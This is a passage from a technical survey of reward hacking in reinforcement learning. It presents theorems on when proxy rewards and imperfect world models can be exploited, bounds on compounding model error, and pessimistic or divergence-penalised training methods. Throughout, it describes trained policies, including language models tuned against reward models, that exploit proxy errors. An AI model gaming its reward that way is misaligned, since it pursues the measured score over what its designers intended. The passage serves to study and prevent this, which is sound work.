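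Such a region exists in the set of all policies, in the set of policies whose return is within some fixed amount of the best, and in the set of policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state. The theorem therefore still applies when a designer considers only good policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

The proof relies on expected return being a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts. Suppose a policy can change two visit counts freely, the true reward is 1 for both, and the proxy reward is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Lowering the first count by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.02 changes the true return by −0.01 and the proxy return by +0.01. Such a change exists whenever the two rewards point in different directions in the space of visit counts, and from any point in an open set, a small enough version of the change stays inside the set.

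A reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is therefore hackable with respect to a reward that captures everything people care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

### Safe proxies for a finite set

More encouragingly, their second theorem shows that if the set of policies is finite, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to that reward.

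The mug example shows how to find such a proxy. The robot can carry the mug carefully, carry it quickly or leave it where it is, with true returns of 7.29, 6.3 and 0 respectively. Suppose the designer gradually lowers the penalty for breakage from its correct value of 20. The quick carry's score rises, and at a penalty of 9 it ties with the careful carry at 7.29. At that penalty the proxy no longer distinguishes the two carries, but it ranks no pair wrongly. Below 9, the quick carry scores higher and the proxy is hackable. The general proof works the same way, by moving gradually from the true reward towards its exact opposite and stopping at the first tie.

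*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the 2026 paper by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, fixes a gap in this theorem. The original version requires only that two policies have different visit counts. But if the robot's only options are the two carries, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and a tie makes the proxy trivial. The same problem arises with more policies if their visit counts all lie on a line. The theorem holds once this case is excluded, and the correction makes little practical difference.

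The theorem also gives a designer only limited help. Finding the tie at a penalty of 9 required knowing the true returns, and there may be few such proxies. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Of the 24 possible rankings without ties, reward functions could produce 12. In each of those 12, only one particular pair of policies could be tied without making all four equal.

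### The same definition for models of the environment

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the same definition for model exploitation, with two transition models in place of the two rewards.

Part of the earlier theory carries over directly. Suppose policies can remember the past, so that one can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best available policy or the worst. If a third policy does as well as mixing with a 60% chance of the best policy in one model and an 80% chance in the other, then mixing with a 70% chance beats it in the first model and loses to it in the second. To rule out such reversals, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical.

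The earlier proof fails for policies that choose an action from the current state alone, as most trained policies do. With two rewards in one environment, both of a policy's returns are weighted sums of the same visit counts, but with two transition models, the policy has a separate set of visit counts under each.

Return is also nonlinear in the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for as long as it stays upright, which it does with probability p at each step. Its expected return is 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.9, this is 10 if p is 1 and 1 if p is 0. If p is 0.5, it is about 1.8, whereas a linear function would give 5.5.

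### The argument from slopes

Bhamidipaty and colleagues solved this problem by comparing how the two returns change as the policy changes. In the mug example, let θ be the probability that the robot chooses the quick carry. The expected returns are then:

| How the return is calculated | Expected return | Effect of choosing the quick carry more often |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward and physics | 7.29 − 0.99θ | Falls |
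| No penalty for breakage | 7.29 + 0.81θ | Rises |
| Simulated gripper never slips | 7.29 + 1.71θ | Rises |

Both faulty proxies increase with θ while the true return decreases, so for any two values of θ, each proxy ranks the worse policy higher. This is true whether the error is in the reward or in the physics.

The slopes don't have to disagree everywhere for a model to be exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes a three-state example in which the true return always rises with θ, but the return under one faulty model falls until θ reaches about 0.3 and then rises. Two policies in the range where it falls are enough to make the model exploitable.

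A real policy has many action probabilities, so its return has a gradient, which combines the slopes in every direction. There are three possibilities:

1. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. The policies on either side of that change form a reversed pair.
2. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, any change that raises one return lowers the other.
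3. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout an open region, the two returns rank all policies identically.

The last case is the hardest to prove. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Because of this, if the gradients of the two models' returns are aligned throughout a small region, they must be aligned everywhere. Any two policies with equal returns under one model are connected by a path along which that return stays constant. The other return must stay constant along the path too, so policies that tie in one model tie in the other, and one return always rises with the other.

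Under the resulting theorem, any two returns that are neither trivial nor equivalent rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, provided the policy set contains an open set. When only the rewards differ, this is the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. When only the transition models differ, it implies that every imperfect world model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies correctly. The theorem also applies when both differ, as in a world model that predicts rewards as well as states.

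### Turning a model error into a reward error

Model errors and reward errors are not interchangeable, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues show how to turn any reversed pair caused by a faulty model into one caused by a faulty reward. They keep the true environment and set the new reward for each state and action to the difference between the two policies' visit counts.

In the mug example, counting only the final events, the quick carry has 0.081 more discounted visits to the sink and 0.09 more to breakage than the careful carry. The new reward therefore gives 0.081 for reaching the sink and 0.09 for breaking the mug. The quick carry scores about 0.074 and the careful carry 0.059, so this reward reverses their order, as the faulty simulator did.

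No designer would reward a robot for breaking mugs. The construction reproduces one reversal but not the rest of the faulty model's scores, so it shows that the two problems are logically connected but doesn't provide a way to repair a simulator by changing the reward.

A faulty reward cannot always be converted into a faulty transition model. Suppose a robot can press a left or a right button, and the true reward gives 1 point for each left press, whatever state the robot is in. A faulty reward gives the point for right presses instead. At γ = 0.9, always pressing left has a true return of 10 and a faulty return of 0, and always pressing right has the reverse. These rewards are hackable, but no faulty transition model can reproduce the reversal, because the true reward depends only on which button the robot presses, not on where it goes next.

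The positive result for finite policy sets does not carry over to transition models either. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has two states, two actions and three policies. The first policy earns 1 point at every step, the second never earns anything, and the third earns 1 point only in the first state. At γ = 0.9, the first policy's return is 10 and the second's is 0 under every transition model, while the third's varies with the model but stays between 0.5 and 9.5. No model can change the ranking, so no model can be both safe and different in its ranking.

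Every model in the example is safe for choosing among the three policies, although the paper presents the result as discouraging. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open what general condition determines when a finite set of policies has an unexploitable model with a different ranking, and they doubt that a simple one exists.

### How large a reversal can be

The theorem about open sets applies equally to catastrophic and negligible reversals. Bounding the size of a reversal requires knowing how much a model's errors can change a policy's return.

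The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration published in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state probabilities over all states and actions. If the rewards are correct, the lemma limits the error in any policy's return to

γδ/(1 − γ)²

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains why this bound is often far too large. The usual proof allows the model to misplace another fraction δ of the probability at every step. With δ = 0.01, that adds up to 200% of the probability after 200 steps, which is impossible.

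Their proof tracks how much of the true and predicted distributions still overlaps. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. With δ = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. Only the part outside the overlap can cause an error in the return, and adding up the discounted errors gives a limit of

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

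No smaller limit holds in general. In the worst case, a robot actually earns 1 point per step forever, but the model predicts a chance δ at each step of entering a state it can never leave and where it earns nothing.

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Original limit on the error, δ = 0.01 | Limit from Lobel and Parr, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
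| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice this limit, because the model may overestimate the value of the first and underestimate the value of the second. Even the improved result guarantees almost nothing at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, where it allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

Errors in the reward accumulate more slowly than errors in the transitions. If the transitions are correct but every reward may be wrong by up to 0.01, the error in the return is at most 0.01/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the bound is 1 point instead of 49.7.

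### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the improved limit to define a less strict kind of exploitation. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the two policies' returns differ by more than ε in both models. Such a reversal requires an error of more than ε in the model's return for at least one of the two policies, so it cannot occur if the error in every policy's return is at most ε.

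Solving for the discount factor gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

No pair of policies is reversed by more than ε if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H. For ε = 1, the largest reward available in one step, H simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101, so making the horizon about ten times longer requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

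The requirement is less strict if the tolerance grows with the horizon. A tolerance of one point is about 9% of the largest possible return at 11 steps but 1% at 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of about 12 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows about 1,100.

The guarantee also allows a real loss greater than ε. A policy that looks only slightly better in the model could be almost 2ε worse in reality, because the proof limits the sum of the gain in the model and the loss in reality.

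The formula quantifies how model errors compound, but it is hard to use with a learned world model because δ is the model's largest error anywhere. The maze model with the false opening was 99.9% accurate on the recordings, but at the faulty wall it predicts with certainty a move that never happens. This makes δ equal to 1, so for ε = 1 the safe horizon is only two steps.

The limit is exact for the worst possible environment but can be very loose for a particular one. For example, the simulator whose gripper never slips has an error of 0.1, and the mug task has rewards between −20 and 10. At γ = 0.9, the limit on a reversal is 142 points, but the quick carry is actually worse by only 0.99.

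### Whether training finds the reversed pair

A proxy can also be hackable without causing trouble in training. The only pairs of policies it ranks wrongly may involve excellent policies with low proxy scores, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a correlated proxy as hackable only if maximising it produces a worse policy than the reference policy.

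In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the path that training takes. In a finite environment, the visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The true and proxy rewards each define a direction of improvement. Training that always takes the steepest route moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then continues along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy return.

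A two-dimensional example shows why the true return can rise and then fall. Let x be the share of rooms a robot cleans and y the share of the time it moves at full speed, and treat these as its visit counts. The proxy return is 2x + y, but speed scuffs the floor, so the true return is 2x − y. Both x and y start at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
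| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Every room clean | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the robot improves mainly by cleaning more rooms, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once every room is clean, it can raise the proxy return further only by moving faster, which lowers the true return. This decline can happen without noise or out-of-distribution inputs, since the proxy's error in rewarding speed is the same size throughout.

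If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true return always rises at first. Each time the path reaches a new face of the solid, it may turn in a direction that lowers the true return. The proxy return rises more slowly after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues show that this makes the true return more likely to fall as training continues.

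To see how often this happens, they trained policies in small grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and environments with random transitions. Each proxy blended the true reward with a second, randomly generated one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

By the theorem about open sets, almost every imperfect proxy in the experiment must rank some pair of policies wrongly, yet about four in five cases showed no such decline. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. It also counts declines of any size.

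### The cost of stopping early

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training if the designer knows that the angle between the true and proxy rewards is at most θ. Training should stop when the next part of the path would raise the proxy return, per unit of distance in visit counts, by less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Beyond that point, the return would begin to fall under at least one reward within θ of the proxy, and that reward could be the true one.

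In the two-dimensional example, the angle is about 53 degrees and its sine is 0.8. The proxy's vector has length √5, or about 2.24, so the threshold is about 1.79. The first stretch raises the proxy return by 2.24 per unit of distance, but the second raises it by only 1, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training once every room is clean, where the true return peaks.

But the designer knows only the angle. A true return of 0.4x + 2.2y has the same length and makes the same angle with the proxy. Under that reward, continuing to the end of training would raise the true return from 2.05 to 2.6. The rule would prevent this gain, even though there would be no decline to avoid.

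In the experiments, the rule prevented the decline in every case, but it reduced the true reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in the environments with random transitions, where the median was about 0.1%, and largest in a grid with a cliff.

The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle and an estimate of the visit counts, and designers rarely have either. If the limit is too low, the true return may fall as far as it would have without the rule, and if it is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues note that estimates of the visit counts can be noisy and take substantial resources to obtain in large environments.

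### Continuous environments and neural networks

The theorems about reversed pairs assume finitely many states and actions. This holds for a language model that writes texts of limited length, even though it has far too many states to list, but not for a robot with continuous joint angles. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous and partly observed environments for future work.

The theorems usually do not apply to policies represented by neural networks. They require an open set of policies, meaning one in which every action probability in every state can change independently. A network usually has far fewer weights than the environment has states, so changing one weight alters the policy's behaviour in many states at once, and the set of policies it can represent contains no open set. Among infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that has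 a safe, simplified proxy and another in which the same simplification fails.

The first step of the argument from slopes also applies to a network whose returns change smoothly with its weights. If the gradients of the true and proxy returns point in different directions at some setting of the weights, a small adjustment can raise one return and lower the other. An imperfect proxy is safe only if this happens at no setting, which seems unlikely for a network with millions of weights. But neither theorem proves that, for such a network, the two returns must rank some pair of policies in opposite order.

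## Keeping the policy where the proxy is accurate

An imperfect proxy does harm only if training reaches a policy that the proxy scores too highly. Designers can make this less likely through pessimism, which lowers each policy's score by as much as that score might be wrong. A short proof shows how much protection this gives.

Let J(π) be a policy's true return, Ĵ(π) its score under the proxy, and u(π) a limit on the difference between the two. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised score, Ĵ − u, and π* the policy that is truly best. Then

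J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − u(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2u(π*)

The first inequality holds because the proxy overestimates π̂ by at most u(π̂), and the second because π̂ has the highest penalised score. The third holds because the proxy underestimates π* by at most u(π*). The chosen policy therefore loses at most 2u(π*) relative to π*, however inaccurate the proxy is for other policies. If the designer maximises Ĵ alone, and π̂ now denotes the resulting policy, the bound is u(π*) + u(π̂). The second term can be very large because π̂ may be a policy whose proxy value is very uncertain.

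Suppose the mug robot's dataset contains 500 careful carries and the five lucky quick ones. A careful carry returns 7.29, or −14.58 if the mug breaks, and a quick carry returns 9, or −18 if it breaks. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true mean return differs from the average of n recorded attempts by at most √(1.84/n) times the gap between the two possible returns. This gives u = 1.3 for the careful carry and 16.4 for the quick one. The penalised scores are 6.0 and −7.4, so the robot carries the mug carefully.

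The guarantee requires good data only about the best policy. It would not change if the dataset contained no quick carries, provided u were large enough to cover anything a quick carry might do. In a worked example in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), the penalty for an action absent from the data is at least as large as the highest return the action could bring.

Subtracting u from Ĵ works only if u is valid. If the designer set u to 1 for the quick carry, that action would have a penalised score of 8 and be chosen. Maximising Ĵ − u favours policies whose u is too small, just as maximising Ĵ favours policies whose score is too high. If the designer forgot the penalty for breakage, a u based on the number of attempts would not be valid either, because more data do not correct that error.

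### Lower values for rare actions

A robot with continuous joint angles never repeats an action exactly, so it cannot simply count attempts. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead builds the pessimism into the training of the value function. In its basic form, conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

α {E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)]} + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − target)²]

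The second term is the usual fit to the Q-learning target. The first lowers the values of actions that the current policy would choose and raises those of recorded actions, and α sets its strength. If the values are stored in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s,a) = target − α [π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1]

where π_β is the behaviour policy. An action loses value if the new policy chooses it more often than the data do.

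Suppose 90% of the recorded carries are careful and 10% are quick, the current policy does each half the time, and α is 1. The quick carry's target falls from 9 to 5, and the careful carry's rises by 0.44 to 7.73, so the policy will shift towards careful carries. The careful carry is now slightly overrated, but the policy's estimated average value is 6.37, below its true average of 6.80. The paper proves that the estimated average over the policy's actions is a lower bound on the true average, under conditions that include slow changes to the policy.

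The average reduction in one update is α times the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

χ²(π‖π_β) = Σ π(a)²/π_β(a) − 1

This is 1.78 in the example. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out this connection. It also shows that CQL did worse on two simulated walkers as the share of random data mixed with expert data grew.

The formula suggests that this happens because the penalty for behaving well grows with the share of bad behaviour in the data. Suppose an expert always takes the same one of ten actions, and a random policy takes all ten equally often. A policy that copies the expert has a chi-squared divergence of 0.8 from data that are half expert and half random, but 4.3 from data that are one-tenth expert and nine-tenths random.

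### Penalties inside a world model

A policy that trains in a learned world model can also reach states that are missing from the data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u(s,a) is an upper bound on the error in the predicted next-state probabilities. The factor λ, which equals γ times an upper bound on a state's value, converts that error into lost return. The discounted penalties along a policy's simulated path add up to its u(π), so the general guarantee applies.

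In the maze whose model has a false opening in a wall, no state is worth more than 10, so λ is 9 at γ = 0.9. The step through the wall never happens in reality, so a valid u is 1 there. If that step is the second of three on the false route, the penalty lowers the route's return from 7.29 to −0.81, which is below the real route's 4.78. If u were only 0.1 at the wall, the false route's return would be 6.48, still higher than the real route's.

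In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks and set u to the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they tune λ by hand. The penalty still helped on 11 of 12 standard datasets, compared with MBPO, the short-rollout method they built on. The exception was Hopper with partly expert data, where the score was 56.0 without the penalty and 23.7 with it, while plain imitation scored 111.9.

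Penalising model error also lets a policy go beyond the behaviour in the recorded data where the model's predictions seem reliable. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favour jumping. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new reward. Their method, MOPO, scored 4,017, and none of the four methods without a world model scored above 1,070.

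Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. Their model follows its ordinary prediction wherever its error is known to be at most α, and everywhere else it moves the policy to a halting state:

P̂(HALT | s,a) = 1 if (s,a) is unknown, with reward −κ at every later step

If the starting states are known, the planner is perfect and κ equals the largest possible reward R, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

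4γRα/(1−γ)² + [2R/(1−γ)] E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters an unknown region. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the second term is 73 if this happens after 100 steps but only 1.3 if it happens after 500. The first term is 4 if α is 0.0001, but 396 if α is 0.01, which guarantees nothing because returns can differ by at most 200.

The practical version treats a state and action as unknown if four networks' predictions of the next state differ too much. When Kidambi and colleagues planned without the halting state, performance at first matched that of older offline methods, but on three of the four robots it could collapse after a few hundred updates. With the halting state, the return in the model never rose far above the real return.

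They also compared scores on the 12 standard datasets, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The table adds Yu and colleagues' scores for imitation.

| Method | Protection against errors | Average score | Hopper, partly expert data | Hopper, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | None | 4.1 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| Imitation | Copies the recorded actions | 25.1 | 111.9 | 1.6 |
| MOPO | Penalty on uncertain predictions | 36.6 | 23.7 | 11.7 |
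| CQL | Lower values for rare actions | 54.9 | 111.0 | 10.8 |
| MOReL | Halting state | 64.4 | 108.7 | 53.6 |

All three pessimistic methods did far better on average than the one without pessimism. The ranking among the three is less informative, because the scores come from different papers and the methods differ in more than their form of pessimism. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

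Researchers still use both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a newer world model to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off imagined attempts when they reach regions where the model is unreliable. The paper shows that this is equivalent to entering a halting state with zero reward, which discourages a policy from going there only if it could have earned positive rewards by continuing.

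### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Errors in the reward itself cannot be identified from the recordings. However, a policy that behaves much like the reference policy is unlikely to find exploits that the reference policy never used. Language model developers therefore subtract the KL penalty introduced earlier, β KL(π‖π_ref), from the proxy score.

Under one condition, this penalty is a valid u, up to a constant. Suppose the proxy's errors under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits how much the average error can change:

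change in average error ≤ σ√(2KL) ≤ β KL + σ²/(2β)

The true improvement is therefore at least the proxy's improvement minus the last expression. The term σ²/(2β) is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one is best.

In the earlier example with standard normal values and errors and β = 0.5, the best policy gained 4 points on the proxy at a distance of 4 nats. The allowance for error is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, so the true gain must be at least 1, and the actual gain was 2.

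This bound holds even if the error depends on the true value, but it can be too weak to be useful. With normally distributed scores, it can guarantee an improvement only if the scores vary more than their errors do. If the errors are heavy-tailed, no suitable σ exists, so catastrophic Goodhart remains possible.

The experimental evidence on KL penalties is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports an OpenAI experiment with a gold reward model in which a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores and, in effect, only stopped training early.

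The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also limits how far each update can move from a recent policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

A later experiment looks more favourable to the KL penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained language models against a small reward model and measured the true reward with a larger one. The true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, and 16.81 after training with the best KL penalty.

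The two findings are compatible. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the penalty with stopping the unpenalised run at its best point, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that stopping early might have worked as well. They also reported the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose that strength this way.

### Correlation under a reference policy

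Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when optimising a correlated proxy produces a policy worse than the reference policy. The reference policy also determines where the correlation is measured. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

This excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in states the reference policy never visits. For example, average speed in the traffic simulation described earlier is a good guide to commuting times while cars behave like human drivers, who hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp.

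The definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale the proxy P and the true reward R so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy can then be split into two parts:

P = rR + √(1−r²) Z

where Z is uncorrelated with R and also has a standard deviation of 1. Under a new policy, the average of Z can rise by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. Rearranging gives

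E_π[R] ≥ (1/r) [E_π[P] − √((1−r²)χ²)]

The new policy must not visit any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation gives no information about the reward there.

With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation is certain to improve the true reward if χ² is below 2.8. The reference policy has a χ² of zero, so the policy with the best lower bound cannot be worse than the reference, though it may be no better. The bound also depends on r, which a designer has to estimate without seeing the true reward everywhere.

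Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to the usual penalty. One is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which increases much more when a rare output becomes common. In the earlier power-law example, the policy that made extreme rewards far more common had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference policy but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. With r = 0.9, the allowance for error is about 138 standard deviations, far more than the apparent gain of 17.

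The other change is to compare the states that the policies visit instead of only their actions. Suppose a robot falls if it steps towards a staircase. Its reference policy does this with probability 0.001 at each step, and a new policy does it with probability 0.01. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps, the chance that the robot has fallen is 63% instead of 10%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a true improvement in general. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

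They tested the penalties in simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. The table shows the true reward at each penalty's best strength, and higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
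| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose simulation, almost all the improvement came from comparing visited states, and switching to chi-squared added little. This fits the staircase example, because giving slightly less insulin each time can eventually take a patient far outside the healthy range. In the language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81. This difference is smaller than the spread between the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

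Comparing visited states is also harder in practice. The divergence has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the states visited by the two policies. They calculate the penalty from this network's output, so its errors can make the penalty too small.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition further. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and choose the policy whose return is highest under the worst of them. With the proxy and true reward rescaled as before, this worst-case return has an exact formula:

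r E_π[P] − √(1−r²) √(χ² − E_π[P]²)

Subtracting E_π[P]² makes the allowance smaller, because part of the change in behaviour produced the higher proxy score. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 under the earlier bound.

The newer bound gives a more accurate guarantee for each policy, and this can change which policy looks best. A little algebra shows that the two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the newer one does not certify any additional policies as better than the reference.

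Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all of their environments, and higher average rewards with less variation over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case result is partly expected, since their method optimises that measure directly. In another version, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the designer can then see from the worst-case reward which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

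### When caution comes too early

The guarantees apply when the designer subtracts a valid u from the same proxy the policy optimises. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report evidence against the common assumption that cautious offline training also makes later online training safer.

They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on preference data with DPO at three levels of conservatism (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three smaller reward models as the proxy reward, and measured how often its answers were correct. Their measure of damage adds up the moments when the proxy reward, relative to its starting value, exceeds accuracy relative to its own starting value. This measure rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

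Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the range of answers the model gives. In their explanation, the three reward models disagree more about these answers, and online training then exploits the disagreement. The average disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

The rest of the mechanism has less support. The three models had almost identical entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are), at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative model's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the paper's conclusion gives answers outside that data as the cause. The paper claims that a higher β lowers entropy, but the proof in its appendix gives the opposite result for a fixed reward.

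The main result is also fragile. Three unrelated numbers appear in increasing order one time in six, so the perfect ranking could easily be due to chance. The strength of the online penalty also rose with β, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline conservatism. For most of training, the relative proxy reward was below relative accuracy, and the damage measure excludes those periods. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more values of β, other models and other tasks.

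Even if the result holds up, it does not contradict the proof. The online stage maximised the average of the reward models without subtracting their disagreement, so it applied no u to the proxy it was optimising. It did penalise distance from the offline model, but nothing shows that this penalty was large enough to cover the reward models' errors. The study is a reason not to assume that a cautious starting point will protect later training on a different proxy.

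### An agent that declines some updates

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe a form of caution that does not keep the policy near a reference. A value-based agent checks each new experience before learning from it:

1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward it expected. If they are close, it learns as usual.
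2. Otherwise, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores both resulting policies with its current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a lower score.

In one test, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points of reward each time the agent steps on it. The strategy that earns the most reward uses the cell repeatedly and pushes the box down. An agent that has already learned to value moving the box up predicts that the new experience would lead to worse behaviour, and rejects it. In a version where collecting the 5 points does not interfere with moving the box, the agent accepts the experience.

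The guarantee resembles the one in the general proof. If the agent's estimate of each policy's true return is off by at most ε, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still add up over many decisions.

Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but they first needed data free of reward hacking. For the grid worlds, this data came from versions with the exploit removed. Most tests also used the true transition model to score the policies. In one grid world, a bucket made every plant look watered, and the method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent a transition model whose predictions the bucket could not distort.

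### What caution rules out

All the methods that limit change or uncertainty can also rule out better behaviour. In the pandemic simulation, training on the true reward improved on the reference policy by 9.6 points, while the best of the six penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested improved on it by 2.0. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise offline methods that keep a policy close to the behaviour policy as too strict to find the best policy.

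This drawback is partly unavoidable with a fixed dataset. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy visits states missing from the data, any offline method can fall far short of that policy in the worst case. Data quality therefore limits what pessimism can achieve. On a simulated four-legged robot, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with the same amount from an untrained one.

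For example, suppose the mug robot gets a better gripper, so that a quick carry breaks the mug only one time in 100. The quick carry is then worth 8.73 and is the better choice. But with five recordings, its u is still 16.4, so the robot continues to carry the mug carefully. If the recorded average matched the true return, the quick carry would need about 176 recordings for its penalised score to overtake the careful carry's. The robot will not collect those recordings by following its pessimistic policy, which never carries the mug quickly.

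## Using several proxies and new data from the real task

Pessimism keeps the policy away from a proxy's errors but does not remove them. Designers can also score each policy with several proxies, so that an error in one has less effect on the score. Or they can test the policy on the real task, add the results to the training data and train again.

### An error in one proxy out of several

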